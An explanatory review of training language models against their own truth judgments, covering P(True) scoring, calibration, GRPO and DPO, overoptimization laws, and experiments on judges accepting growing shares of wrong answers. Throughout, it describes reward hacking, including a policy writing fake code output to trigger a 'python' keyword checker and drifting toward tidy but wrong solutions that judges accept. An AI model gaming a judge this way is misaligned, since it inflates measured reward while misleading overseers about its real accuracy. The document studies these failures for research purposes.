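# Training a language model against its own truth judgments, and whether this corrupts them

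## What a truth judgment is and how it becomes a reward

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. A researcher can get a truth judgment from these probabilities by showing the model a question and a proposed answer, asking whether the answer is correct, and reading off the probability of "True" or "Yes" as the next token. Self-judged training uses this probability as the reward, so nobody has to supply the right answer. Training makes the model more likely to give high-scoring answers and less likely to give low-scoring ones.

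The policy is the model being trained, in its role as the producer of answers. The judge is the model that scores an answer for correctness without access to the right one. It may be the policy itself, an older copy of it or another model, and some papers call it a verifier or an evaluator. Ground truth is correctness established without the judge, e.g. by an answer key, a unit test or a rule-based check. The main worry about self-judged training is reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the improvement it stands for. Here, the policy would learn to write false answers that the judge accepts. Another worry is that the judge itself gets worse when it shares weights with the policy.

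### Reading a probability off one token

Most later work builds on a procedure from *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The prompt gives a question and a proposed answer, asks whether that answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and ends where the letter should come. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)". The proposed answer may be a single name or a long worked solution. The model writes no reasoning before its verdict.

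Newer papers mostly ask for Yes or No. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, take the probabilities of the two words at the first position of the reply and normalise them:

P(True) = p(Yes) / (p(Yes) + p(No))

The division matters because a model also puts some probability on other tokens, and how much varies from question to question. When Google's Gemma-3-4B was tested on trivia questions, a randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one only 52% of the time before normalisation and 78% of the time after it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) uses the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", where logits are the raw scores that the network converts into probabilities. The logistic function converts this difference into exactly the normalised probability above, so the two papers measure the same thing on different scales.

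### Calibration and discrimination

A judge is calibrated if the probabilities it assigns to answers match how often those answers are right. For example, 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 should be right. The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge. To compute it, researchers sort answers into bins by score, take the absolute difference between the average score and the share of right answers in each bin, and average those differences.

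Discrimination is the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. For a judge that accepts or rejects answers, it equals the true-positive rate (the share of right answers the judge accepts) minus the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers it accepts). At zero, the verdict carries no information about whether an answer is right. When a judge gives scores and there is no fixed threshold for accepting an answer, papers report the AUROC, or AUC, which is the chance that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means that every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

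The two properties can come apart completely. The following numbers are invented, for three judges that each score 50 right and 50 wrong answers.

| Judge | Scores on the right answers | Scores on the wrong answers | Calibration error | Discrimination, accepting from 0.5 | Discrimination, accepting from 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 on all | 0.50 on all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.95 on all | 0.70 on all | 0.375 | 0 | 1 |
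| C | 0.90 on 45, 0.10 on 5 | 0.10 on 45, 0.90 on 5 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Judge A is perfectly calibrated but useless as a source of reward. Judge B gives some wrong answers 0.70, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so moving the threshold is enough to correct its verdicts.

Current models look more like B than like A. Xie and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.83 and a calibration error of 0.26 for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on trivia questions, 54% of which it answered correctly. They attribute the poor calibration to reinforcement learning, which concentrates probability on whatever earns reward. Their theoretical argument is plausible, but their experiment supports it only in part. Further reinforcement learning on the same model barely changed the average AUROC (0.809 against 0.806) and slightly lowered the calibration error, from 0.163 to 0.135. Supervised training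 on the same data did much better on both measures (0.879 and 0.034).

### How good the judgments were in 2022, and since

Kadavath and colleagues tested models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters, nearly all of them pretrained with no later training on human feedback. They started with an easy case, in which the model judged the correct option and one random incorrect option for each multiple-choice question in BIG Bench, a large collection of test tasks. The largest model was well calibrated on this task, apart from some overconfidence near probabilities of 0 and 1.

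Judging its own answers was harder for the model. The tasks were trivia, filling in a missing word in a passage, arithmetic, grade-school word problems (the GSM8K dataset, which most later experiments also use) and Python functions. Without worked examples from the same task in the prompt, P(True) separated right from wrong answers noticeably but was poorly calibrated; almost every arithmetic answer scored above 0.5. With twenty examples, calibration became reasonable, but the separation improved much less. Answers with P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than answers in general. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on the short-answer tasks.

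Some of the good calibration was trivial, because the smaller models got nearly every word problem and program wrong, so uniformly low scores were well calibrated. Answers written by small models were also easier to classify for judges of every size, which bears more directly on self-judged training. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own samples may lie close to its own boundary between valid and invalid. If so, a policy that judges itself is judging the answers that are hardest for it to classify.

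The 2022 figures do not hold for chat models. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, before and after instruction tuning. The calibration error of P(True) was higher after tuning in all six, rising from 0.03 to 0.11 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.04 to 0.32 for Gemma 3 27B. The researchers also placed the same answer in either the model's own earlier message or the user's message, and P(True) was 0.16 higher on average when the answer was in the model's message. The 2022 models could not distinguish their own text from anyone else's, so this bias could not arise in the same form. In a chat model, the bias depends on the layout of the judging prompt, which whoever builds the reward can easily change.

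### Why use such a judgment as a reward

The most obvious reason to use a model's judgments as a reward is that labels are scarce. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, note that human feedback does not scale and that automatic checkers cover only narrow domains. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, faced a related problem with mathematical proofs. A proof often has no final number to check against an answer key, and even when it does, flawed reasoning can still reach the right number. Another reason is computing time. When Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, used a separate grading model, grading took 70 to 80% of the time in each training step. Having the model being trained grade its own answers shortened the step by up to 30%.

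The other argument is that checking is often easier than solving. Kadavath and colleagues found that the gap between a model's overall accuracy and its accuracy on answers with P(True) above 0.5 widened with model size, and they took this as a sign that verification improves faster than generation. But this applies only if the judge does check. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, holds that a judge shown a finished answer scores how plausible it looks, which is a different and easier task. Shao and colleagues similarly found that, before they trained for self-assessment, a model asked to write and assess a proof in one go tended to declare it correct even when a separate verifier easily found the flaws.

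*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) brought self-judgment into model training on a larger scale. Its model, built on Llama 2 70B, graded its own responses to general instructions over successive rounds of training. On a standard leaderboard where GPT-4 chose the winners, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 10% to 20%, but its mathematics and logical reasoning did not improve. In 2025, Ye and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on its own grades of medical dialogues, which it judged against checklists written by physicians. Its score on the hard part of the HealthBench test, graded by GPT-4.1, rose from 0.147 to 0.500. Ye and colleagues note that the open-weight model Kimi K2 also used a self-critique reward. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the highest human score was 90.

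In 2026 Rentschler and Roberts trained a model on GSM8K with a reward that came only from simply asking whether the answer was correct, and accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% in a short run. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) has since applied the method to moral argumentation, which has no answer key and where the only outside standard is which of two arguments people prefer. Its 4-billion-parameter judge left a third of the pairs undecided and agreed with people's preference in 78.5% of the rest.

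### Three ways to train on a score

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the policy writes a group of answers to each question, typically four to eight in the experiments here, and the judge scores them. Each answer then receives an advantage, which *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) gives as the answer's reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move the policy. The group mean replaces the second network that older methods trained to predict the expected reward. Suppose the judge accepts three answers out of four, one of them wrong. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and each accepted answer has an advantage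 of +0.58, so the update favors the wrong answer as much as the two right ones. If the judge accepts all four, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to the update, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out. Continuous scores nearly always differ at least slightly, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies even trivial differences. Rentschler and Roberts omit the division because it weights questions unevenly by difficulty. GRPO normally includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Wang and Ye and colleagues both train without it, so nothing in their objective keeps the policy near the kind of answers that the judge scored at the outset.

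Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) needs pairs: for one question, a preferred answer y₊ and a rejected answer y₋. Its starting point is the policy that would maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence from a reference model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out, that optimal policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where r is the reward. Solving for r gives β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the question alone, and this term cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same question. What remains is a loss on the policy itself:

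loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x)) ] )

Here σ is the logistic function. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced this method for learning from human preferences with an ordinary cross-entropy loss and no reinforcement learning. In self-judged training, the judge replaces the humans. The loss uses only the judge's ranking of the two answers, so the policy moves toward the preferred one even if both are wrong.

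In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the user keeps the one the judge scores highest. This changes no weights, but it still favors answers the judge scores highly, whether or not they are right, and the effect grows with N. Suppose that on every task 30% of a model's programs are right, and that the judge accepts 90% of right programs and 40% of wrong ones. A single program passes with probability 0.55. Among sixteen programs at least one almost always passes, so the judge approves nearly every selected program, but slightly under half of them are right (0.27 out of 0.55). Zhou uses selection from sixteen programs as a low-compute stand-in for training against the judge, and Shao and colleagues use self-assigned grades to pick the best of 32 proofs.

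### Choices in building the reward

The score can enter training in several forms. Rentschler and Roberts use the logarithm of the probability of "Yes". A rise from 0.01 to 0.1 then adds as much reward as a rise from 0.1 to 1, so the largest gains come from raising probabilities that are near zero. Wang rescales the logit difference to a number between 0 and 1, using two constants fitted on answers from before training. This can improve calibration but doesn't change the ranking of answers. Thresholding, as in Zhou's experiments, treats 0.51 and 0.99 the same and makes the result depend on calibration, as with Judge B. The score can also be a stated grade, a number that the judge writes out, usually after some reasoning. This takes more computation, and because sampled grades vary, Yuan and colleagues average three of them.

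The judgment also depends on what the judge is shown. A judge that sees the whole solution can in principle find a faulty step, but it may also accept that step because it is fluently written. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) attributes misleading effects to the mere presence of a reasoning chain, and finds much the same pattern whether a model judges its own answer or acts as an outside judge. A judge that sees only the final answer must either solve the problem itself or go by how likely the answer looks.

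The score can come from a frozen judge, which keeps the same weights throughout training and may be a copy of the starting policy, or from a live judge, which uses the policy's current weights and so changes with every update. GRPO treats the reward as a given number and adjusts the weights only to change the answers, so any change in a live judge's verdicts is a side effect. Yuan and colleagues deliberately chose a changing judge because they argue that a frozen one cannot improve along with the policy and eventually limits the policy's improvement.

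In DeepSeekMath-V2, the grade is itself a trained output. The policy writes a proof and then a self-assessment with a grade of 0, 0.5 or 1. An external verifier, whose first version learned from grades by mathematical experts, also grades the proof. The verifier's grade makes up 76% of the reward, and the other 24% depends on how close the policy's grade is to the verifier's and on how sound the self-assessment is. A policy that writes a worthless proof and grades it 0 can still earn 0.24, but it earns nothing if it grades the same proof 1. The external verifier is essential because there is a formal proof that, if the policy's own grade were the reward, training would favour the top grade whatever the answer.

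| Work | Form of the reward | What the judge receives | Judge's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | Grade from 0 to 5; best and worst answers form a DPO pair | Instruction and full response | The policy's own, updated between rounds |
| Ye and colleagues | Share of checklist points earned; GRPO | Dialogue, response and checklist item | Live |
| Shao and colleagues | Grade of 0, 0.5 or 1, plus a reward for accurate self-grading; GRPO | Problem, full proof and grading rules | Separate verifier, retrained between iterations |
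| Rentschler and Roberts | Log-probability of "Yes"; variant of GRPO | Problem, full solution and extracted answer | Live or frozen |
| Zhou | Verdict at a threshold of 0.5; accepted and rejected answers form a DPO pair | Question and answer | Same model as the policy in the main experiment |
| Wang | Rescaled logit difference; GRPO | Problem and full solution | Frozen, a different model from the policy |

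### Four meanings of "corrupts"

The claim that training of this kind corrupts a model's truth judgments can mean four things, and each needs its own measurement.

Training may shift the policy toward answers that the judge gets wrong, even if the judge itself doesn't change. This can be detected by keeping the judge fixed and comparing its verdicts on answers from different stages of training. Zhou used the judge as it was before training to evaluate the policy's wrong answers from before and after a round of training. The judge accepted 65% of the earlier wrong answers and 89% of the later ones, although the number of wrong answers had hardly changed.

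Alternatively, the judge may become more lenient. Testing for this requires scoring the same answers with each version of the judge. If the true-positive rate rises from 0.80 to 0.90 and the false-positive rate from 0.30 to 0.40, the judge accepts more true and more false answers, but the difference between the two rates is still 0.50, so by that measure it discriminates as well as before. Its calibration is worse, but raising the threshold may be enough to fix that.

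A judge can also lose the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, so that its discrimination on a fixed set of answers falls toward zero and changing the threshold does not help. A drop on the policy's latest answers does not establish this, because it can happen when the judge has not changed. In Zhou's experiment, a Llama judge that took no part in the training, and whose weights stayed the same, dropped in discrimination from 0.27 to 0.08 on the policy's new answers. Ye and colleagues did test on fixed material. They compared their model's gradings with physicians' gradings before and after reinforcement learning against a static grader. Agreement was 0.670 before and 0.675 after, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

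The most serious possibility is that the model loses the knowledge itself and can no longer work out the right answer, even when it solves the problem from scratch. Bad verdicts are weak evidence of this loss. In Zhou's experiment, the Qwen3-4B judge's discrimination on shown answers fell to 0.06, but it still solved 93% of the same problems without seeing the policy's answer.

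## Estimating before training how far the judge can be fooled

A first estimate of the risk needs a sample of the starting policy's answers, with the judge's verdict and the ground truth for each. These give the policy's accuracy A, the judge's true-positive rate T and its false-positive rate F. These three numbers are enough to calculate how much the judge overstates the policy's accuracy and how much larger that overstatement could get.

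Estimating how far a judge can be fooled requires ground truth. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that verdicts alone cannot reveal accepted errors, however many verdicts a trainer collects. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check such as an answer key or a test suite supplies the reward.) If a judge accepts 70% of a policy's answers, all of those accepted answers might be right, or only a third of them. The verdicts, rewards and weight updates would be the same in both cases, so a monitor with access only to the training record cannot distinguish them.

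### The gap and its ceiling

The judge accepts a share T of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so the share it accepts overall is

p = AT + (1 − A)F

Subtracting the accuracy gives the judge–truth gap:

gap = p − A = (1 − A)F − A(1 − T)

Here (1 − A)F is the share of all answers that are wrong but accepted, and A(1 − T) is the share that are right but rejected. Since F cannot exceed 1 and A(1 − T) cannot be negative,

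gap ≤ 1 − A

Only wrong answers can raise the judge's estimate of a policy's accuracy above the true figure, so the judge can overstate accuracy more when the policy is often wrong. A judge that accepts every answer overstates accuracy by five points if the policy is right 95% of the time, and by eighty points if it is right 20% of the time.

A bad judge can still have a small gap, because its two kinds of error can cancel out. A judge that flips a coin, for example, has no gap on a policy that is right half the time.

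### What an accepted answer is worth

Training reinforces the answers that the judge accepts, so it matters how many of those are right. By Bayes' rule, the share is

P(right | accepted) = AT / (AT + (1 − A)F)

Zhou supplies the figures for a worked example: Qwen3-4B, trained on its own verdicts on GSM8K problems and made to answer without reasoning first.

| | A | T | F | Share accepted | Gap | Share of accepted answers that are right |
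|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.209 | 0.964 | 0.651 | 0.716 | 0.507 | 0.28 |
| After training | 0.202 | 0.965 | 0.906 | 0.918 | 0.716 | 0.21 |

Before training, the judge overstated the policy's accuracy by 51 points, and about 28% of the answers it accepted were right. After training, about 21% were right, close to the 20% expected from accepting every answer. (Zhou reports a post-training gap of 0.735, which is slightly larger than the gap calculated from T and F in the table because it averages three runs, while T and F come from the least inflated run.)

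When the judge accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is right are multiplied by T/F, which was 1.48 before training and 1.07 after it. The starting judge would be far more useful with a better policy. If 80% of that policy's answers were right, 86% of the accepted ones would be. With a policy that is right only 21% of the time, F would have to fall below 3% for 90% of accepted answers to be right.

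Moya and colleagues work with the complement, the share q of accepted answers that are wrong, and ask when it grows during training. They assume a fixed judge that never rejects a right answer, so that accuracy equals p(1 − q). Accuracy then falls while reward rises whenever

p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

that is, when the shift toward wrong answers within the accepted group costs more than the growth of the group brings in. The growth rate of q has two components. One is never negative and is proportional to q itself, so a high starting share of accepted errors favors further growth. The other depends on whether the update that makes right answers likelier than rejected ones also makes accepted errors likelier than right answers. It can have either sign, and no count of verdicts gives its value. In Zhou's example q was already 0.72 at the start.

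### How close real training comes to the ceiling

The bound gap ≤ 1 − A follows from arithmetic, although Zhou presents it as falsifiable. The judge can accept at most 100% of the answers, so no experiment could violate the bound if A is measured at the same time as the gap. The bound can fail only if A is the accuracy before training and training makes the policy less accurate. The empirical finding is how close the gap comes to 1 − A after training.

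| Setting | Accuracy before training | Ceiling (1 − A) | Observed gap | Part of the ceiling used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no reasoning | 0.209 | 0.791 | 0.735 | 93% |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 0.320 | 0.680 | 0.620 | 91% |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.836 | 0.164 | 0.086 | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA | 0.893 | 0.107 | −0.041 | none |

On TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, the gap is negative because the judge rejected more right answers than it accepted wrong ones. The row for reasoned answers comes from a single run.

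The same 4-billion-parameter model appears at both ends of the table, so exposure depends on the policy's error rate on the task in the format used. Model size and question difficulty are poor guides to it. GSM8K, a grade-school test, produced the largest gap when the model had to answer without reasoning. On much harder competition problems, where the model could reason and got 64% right, the gap before training was only 0.086.

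Zhou also proposes a risk score, F(1 − A), computed before training, for ranking settings by their vulnerability. It is the share of the starting policy's answers that are wrong but accepted. The score does agree with one broad contrast. When Llama-3.1-8B served as policy and judge it accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start, and training inflated its verdicts less than Qwen's. Within the Qwen3 family the ranking fails, as the figures from Zhou's comparison of four sizes show. (That comparison used 128 questions, which were somewhat easier for the 4B model than the full test.)

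| Model | A before | F before | Risk score F(1 − A) | Ceiling (1 − A) | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 0.180 | 0.673 | 0.55 | 0.820 | 0.635 |
| 4B | 0.305 | 0.652 | 0.45 | 0.695 | 0.609 |
| 8B | 0.320 | 0.441 | 0.30 | 0.680 | 0.620 |
| 14B | 0.422 | 0.608 | 0.35 | 0.578 | 0.531 |

The 8B model has the lowest risk score but the second-largest gap. Ranking by 1 − A alone comes closer, since it only swaps the 4B and 8B models, whose gaps differ by about 0.01. This suggests that a strict judge gives less protection than the score implies, though the evidence is only four models from one family. The score also doesn't predict the size of the gap. For a programming task, Zhou puts the score at about 0.31, and just picking the judge's favorite among sixteen programs raised the gap from 0.20 to 0.588.

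All of this applies to a judge that scores the answer it is shown. If the judge must first commit to its own answer, the ceiling on F depends on how often it can solve the problem.

### Why the starting rates are not enough

F is the weakest part of any such estimate because it describes wrong answers that have not yet been optimized for the judge's approval. F would rise during training even if the policy learned nothing new, because training makes rejected answers rarer, so the judge accepts a larger share of the wrong answers that remain.

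*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) uses this pure filtering as its baseline. If the reward is 0 or 1 and a KL penalty ties the policy to its starting point, the ideal policy multiplies the probability of every accepted answer to a question by the same factor. Accepted right and wrong answers therefore keep their original proportions. If all questions are treated as alike, Zhou's starting figures then predict that the judge will accept every answer after training but only 28% will be right, a gap of 0.72. The real gap was about that size, but accuracy stayed at 20%. Training may have favored the accepted errors over the right answers, or the model may have gotten much the same fifth of the questions right on every attempt, which would have left filtering little to improve. The pooled rates are not enough to tell which happened.

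How much harm a given F does depends on the kind of error the judge makes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, distinguishes random errors from errors that follow some property of the answer. With random errors, the average reward is F for a wrong answer and T for a right one. Subtracting the group's mean reward leaves a learning signal proportional to T − F, the judge's discrimination. Any positive value moves the policy in the right direction, even if slowly. One model in the survey rose from 5% to 72% on a mathematics test when the rewards for 40% of the questions were flipped, compared with 76% with clean rewards. Zhou's judge started with a discrimination of 0.31, so if its errors had been random, accuracy should have gone up.

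A policy can learn to trigger some of a judge's errors. Gupta and Joshi summarize experiments by Egashira and colleagues, who planted such errors in an otherwise correct checker for arithmetic tasks. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6%, against 85.6% with the correct checker. When it accepted any answer that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss of accuracy tracked how often the starting policy produced the trigger, multiplied by the advantage it gained from doing so. Both can be estimated before training, but only for a trigger that somebody has already thought of.

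F also depends on which model wrote the answers. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), 15 models judged their own and one another's answers, and they caught a far smaller share of strong models' errors than of weak models' errors. The paper attributes this to weak models contradicting themselves and making other surface mistakes that are easy to spot. Gupta and Joshi report that one judge's F rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the models writing the answers improved. A stronger policy makes fewer errors, but the judge misses a larger share of them. An F measured on a public benchmark or on another model's answers may therefore be badly wrong for the policy being trained.

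The same problem affects reward models, which are networks trained to score answers. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that training applies a reward model only to the policy's own outputs, so its accuracy on answer pairs from other sources can be misleading. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) reports a case in which accuracy on RewardBench2, a standard benchmark, correlated negatively with how much the policy improved. Accuracy on examples from the training set predicted the improvement considerably better.

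In *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of methods for judging robot behavior, Wan, Yue and colleagues argue that how to evaluate a judge depends on how its scores are used. When a judge filters a fixed collection of recordings, its errors average out, so average accuracy is a reasonable measure. When it supplies a training reward, training pushes the policy toward high scores, and one rare region of wrong scores can ruin the result.

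Static accuracy still has some value as a coarse screen. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. They recommend reporting both error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training. They note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how much a static audit understates the problem.

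### The overoptimization curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of this effect, using reward models, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how far a policy can be optimized against an imperfect reward before the true objective suffers. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of humans. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked the score the gold model gave it.

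The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the starting one, the gold score followed

best-of-N: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero gives a peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-N and at d = exp(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, so a larger β means an earlier peak. Larger proxies had a smaller β. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000, and its predictions held up to N = 60,000.

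Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold score mainly to optimization moving the policy away from the kind of answers the proxy was trained on, where the relation between proxy and gold scores is weaker. Independent noise in the proxy would not explain the fall. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting answers with higher proxy scores would always raise the expected gold score, though by less than the rise in proxy score. A KL penalty did not improve the gold score attainable at a given distance from the starting policy. Its effect was similar to stopping training early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on the training settings.

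*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO (the method Zhou used) and related methods. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a language model judged medical answers against checklists during training. With a weak judge, the policy's score on an outside benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost 25% of its gain by step 450. With a strong judge, the score was still improving at the end. Before training, the weak judge had agreed with a reference panel on 76–82% of verdicts and the strong one on 92%, so in this case the static figures correctly indicated which judge was better.

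Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, added the amount of data behind the reward model. In their theory the largest achievable gain in true reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond K ≈ log M, further optimization has nothing reliable to work with. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the formula fitted well, though plain log M did almost as well in several settings. The returns are slow: five hundred times as much data raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. Their experiments used best-of-N and a reweighting of sampled answers, and did not train a policy.

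A trainer can't use any of these curves to choose a safe stopping point in advance, because the constants α and β are fitted to runs in which someone has already optimized against the proxy and measured the true score. The law with M also doesn't carry over directly, since a language model that is simply asked whether an answer is true did not learn to judge this from a known number of comparisons.

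### Two repairs that look equally good

Gao and colleagues guessed that two reward models with equal error on held-out data would be equally robust to optimization, and found weak evidence for this. Li and colleagues have since found a counterexample for a related measure, the number of wrong answers a judge accepts.

The researchers used a setting small enough that they could calculate everything exactly. A transformer with about 100,000 parameters answers 64 single-digit multiplication problems, and each answer is one of 100 two-digit strings. For each problem, the checker accepts the right product, one wrong string shared by all the problems, and one wrong string specific to that problem. The researchers compared two repairs to the checker. One removed the shared string, and the other removed all the problem-specific strings. Both eliminated the same number of accepted errors, so an audit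 that counts errors would rate them equally.

Trained from the same starting model, the policy reached a true accuracy of 98.7% with the common string removed and 90.9% with the individual strings removed. At three times the learning rate, the difference averaged 38 points over ten runs. The checker's own reward was at least 0.973 in every condition, so the lower accuracy could not be detected from it.

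This happens because the problems share weights. Each time the checker accepts a wrong string on one problem, that string becomes more likely on others too, and each rejection makes it less likely. If the checker accepts a string on every problem, there are no rejections to counteract this. When Li and colleagues gave every problem separate parameters, the difference between the repairs was only 6 points, so most of the difference at the higher learning rate came from sharing. At the lower rate, they could not show that sharing contributed anything.

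This suggests that a trainer choosing which of a judge's errors to fix should start with mistakes that the policy already makes on many questions and that the judge usually accepts. It is unknown whether this holds for full-sized language models. In those models, a mistake shared across questions would more likely be a common flaw in reasoning than an identical string. Li and colleagues also planted their errors in the starting model instead of letting the policy discover them.

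## Training against a judge that stays fixed

A judge whose weights never change can still accept a growing share of wrong answers during training. Its false-positive rate F is an average over the wrong answers the policy currently writes, and training changes which wrong answers it writes. Suppose a policy makes two kinds of mistake, careless and plausible, and the judge accepts 10% of the careless ones and 95% of the plausible ones (the numbers are invented). If plausible mistakes make up a tenth of the total, F is about 0.19. If they grow to nine tenths, F rises to about 0.87.

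Training produces such a shift because each update makes accepted answers more likely, whether they are right or wrong. The next samples contain more answers like these, with small variations, and further updates favor the variations that the judge accepts most reliably. In effect, training searches the answers the policy can write for ones the judge accepts. With GRPO, the search ends when nearly all answers pass, because a group of answers with equal rewards produces no update.

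Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, followed this search in an arithmetic task with deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker also accepted answers close to the right one, F rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, and accuracy stalled below the level that a correct checker produced. The policy that collapsed when it was rewarded for the word "python" learned to write Python-like code followed by an arbitrary number presented as the code's output. A checker's error rate predicted the damage poorly. Errors on one side of the right answer could cause a collapse, while errors on both sides, at a higher rate, caused only a plateau.

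### Self-play on grade-school mathematics

Zhou ran the most direct test of a plain truth judgment. The policy, Qwen3-4B in the main runs, answered GSM8K problems with its reasoning mode off, using a fixed format that held a final answer and a short trace of the working. In each of two rounds, it wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions. The same model scored them, and Zhou trained with DPO on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer, for at most 96 optimizer steps per round. Zhou measured actual accuracy by exact match with the answer key on the 1,319 test questions.

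Across three runs with different random seeds, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 0.716 to an average of 0.938, while accuracy stayed near 0.20. When Zhou extended training to five rounds, acceptance stayed near 0.9 and accuracy did not change measurably.

In the first round, the judge was the untrained model, which scored all the answers before DPO began. Zhou does not specify whether the second-round judge kept those weights or used the updated ones, so the evidence about a fixed judge comes from re-scoring wrong answers with the judge from before training. The share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 65% to 89% for the 4B model, from 44% to 93% for the 8B model, and from 60% to 89% for the 14B model. Only the answers differed, so changes in the judge's weights cannot explain the rise.

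A control run makes it unlikely that DPO itself was the cause. Zhou kept the data and the algorithm but rewarded exact matches with the answer key. The judge–truth gap moved by less than 0.01, whereas the judge's acceptance rose by 0.14 in the matching run with judge rewards. However, accuracy in the control rose by only three points, so the policy learned little in so short a run even with a perfect reward. The flat accuracy under the judge's reward is therefore weak evidence that the judge's errors blocked learning.

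The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were mostly tidy solutions with faulty arithmetic. They were shorter on average than the wrong answers it had accepted before, so padding does not explain why they passed.

The policy might still have found quirks specific to one model. To test this, Zhou gave the same answers to judges that were not used in the training.

| Judge | F before training | F after training | Discrimination before | Discrimination after |
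|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model as the policy) | 0.651 | 0.906 | 0.313 | 0.059 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.585 | 0.833 | 0.360 | 0.102 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.569 | 0.766 | 0.377 | 0.165 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.568 | 0.270 | 0.082 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.764 | 0.918 | 0.207 | 0.051 |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, and using a larger Qwen judge reduced this only modestly. Adding the two columns gives the true-positive rate, which fell from 0.75 to 0.65 for Llama and hardly changed for the others. For Llama, the increase in wrong answers accepted is smaller than the drop in discrimination suggests, because slightly more than half of that drop comes from rejecting right answers.

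In one set of runs, Llama also supplied the reward, so the judge stayed frozen and only the Qwen policy changed. The gap ended at 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.09 over three seeds. Llama's error rates on the starting policy's answers imply that the gap was already around 0.3, so the increase was much smaller than under self-judging.

### How far Zhou's result extends

Zhou suppressed the policy's reasoning to keep its accuracy low on an easy test. When the policy could reason, the gap after training was far smaller, though only one run tested this. The suppression also left the judge and the policy further apart in ability than they would be in ordinary self-judged training. The judge could solve nearly all of these problems, while the policy could solve only a fifth of them without reasoning. It is hard to tell which way this difference in ability biases the result. A more capable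 judge should catch more errors, but this one had at most 256 tokens for its verdict and accepted most wrong answers.

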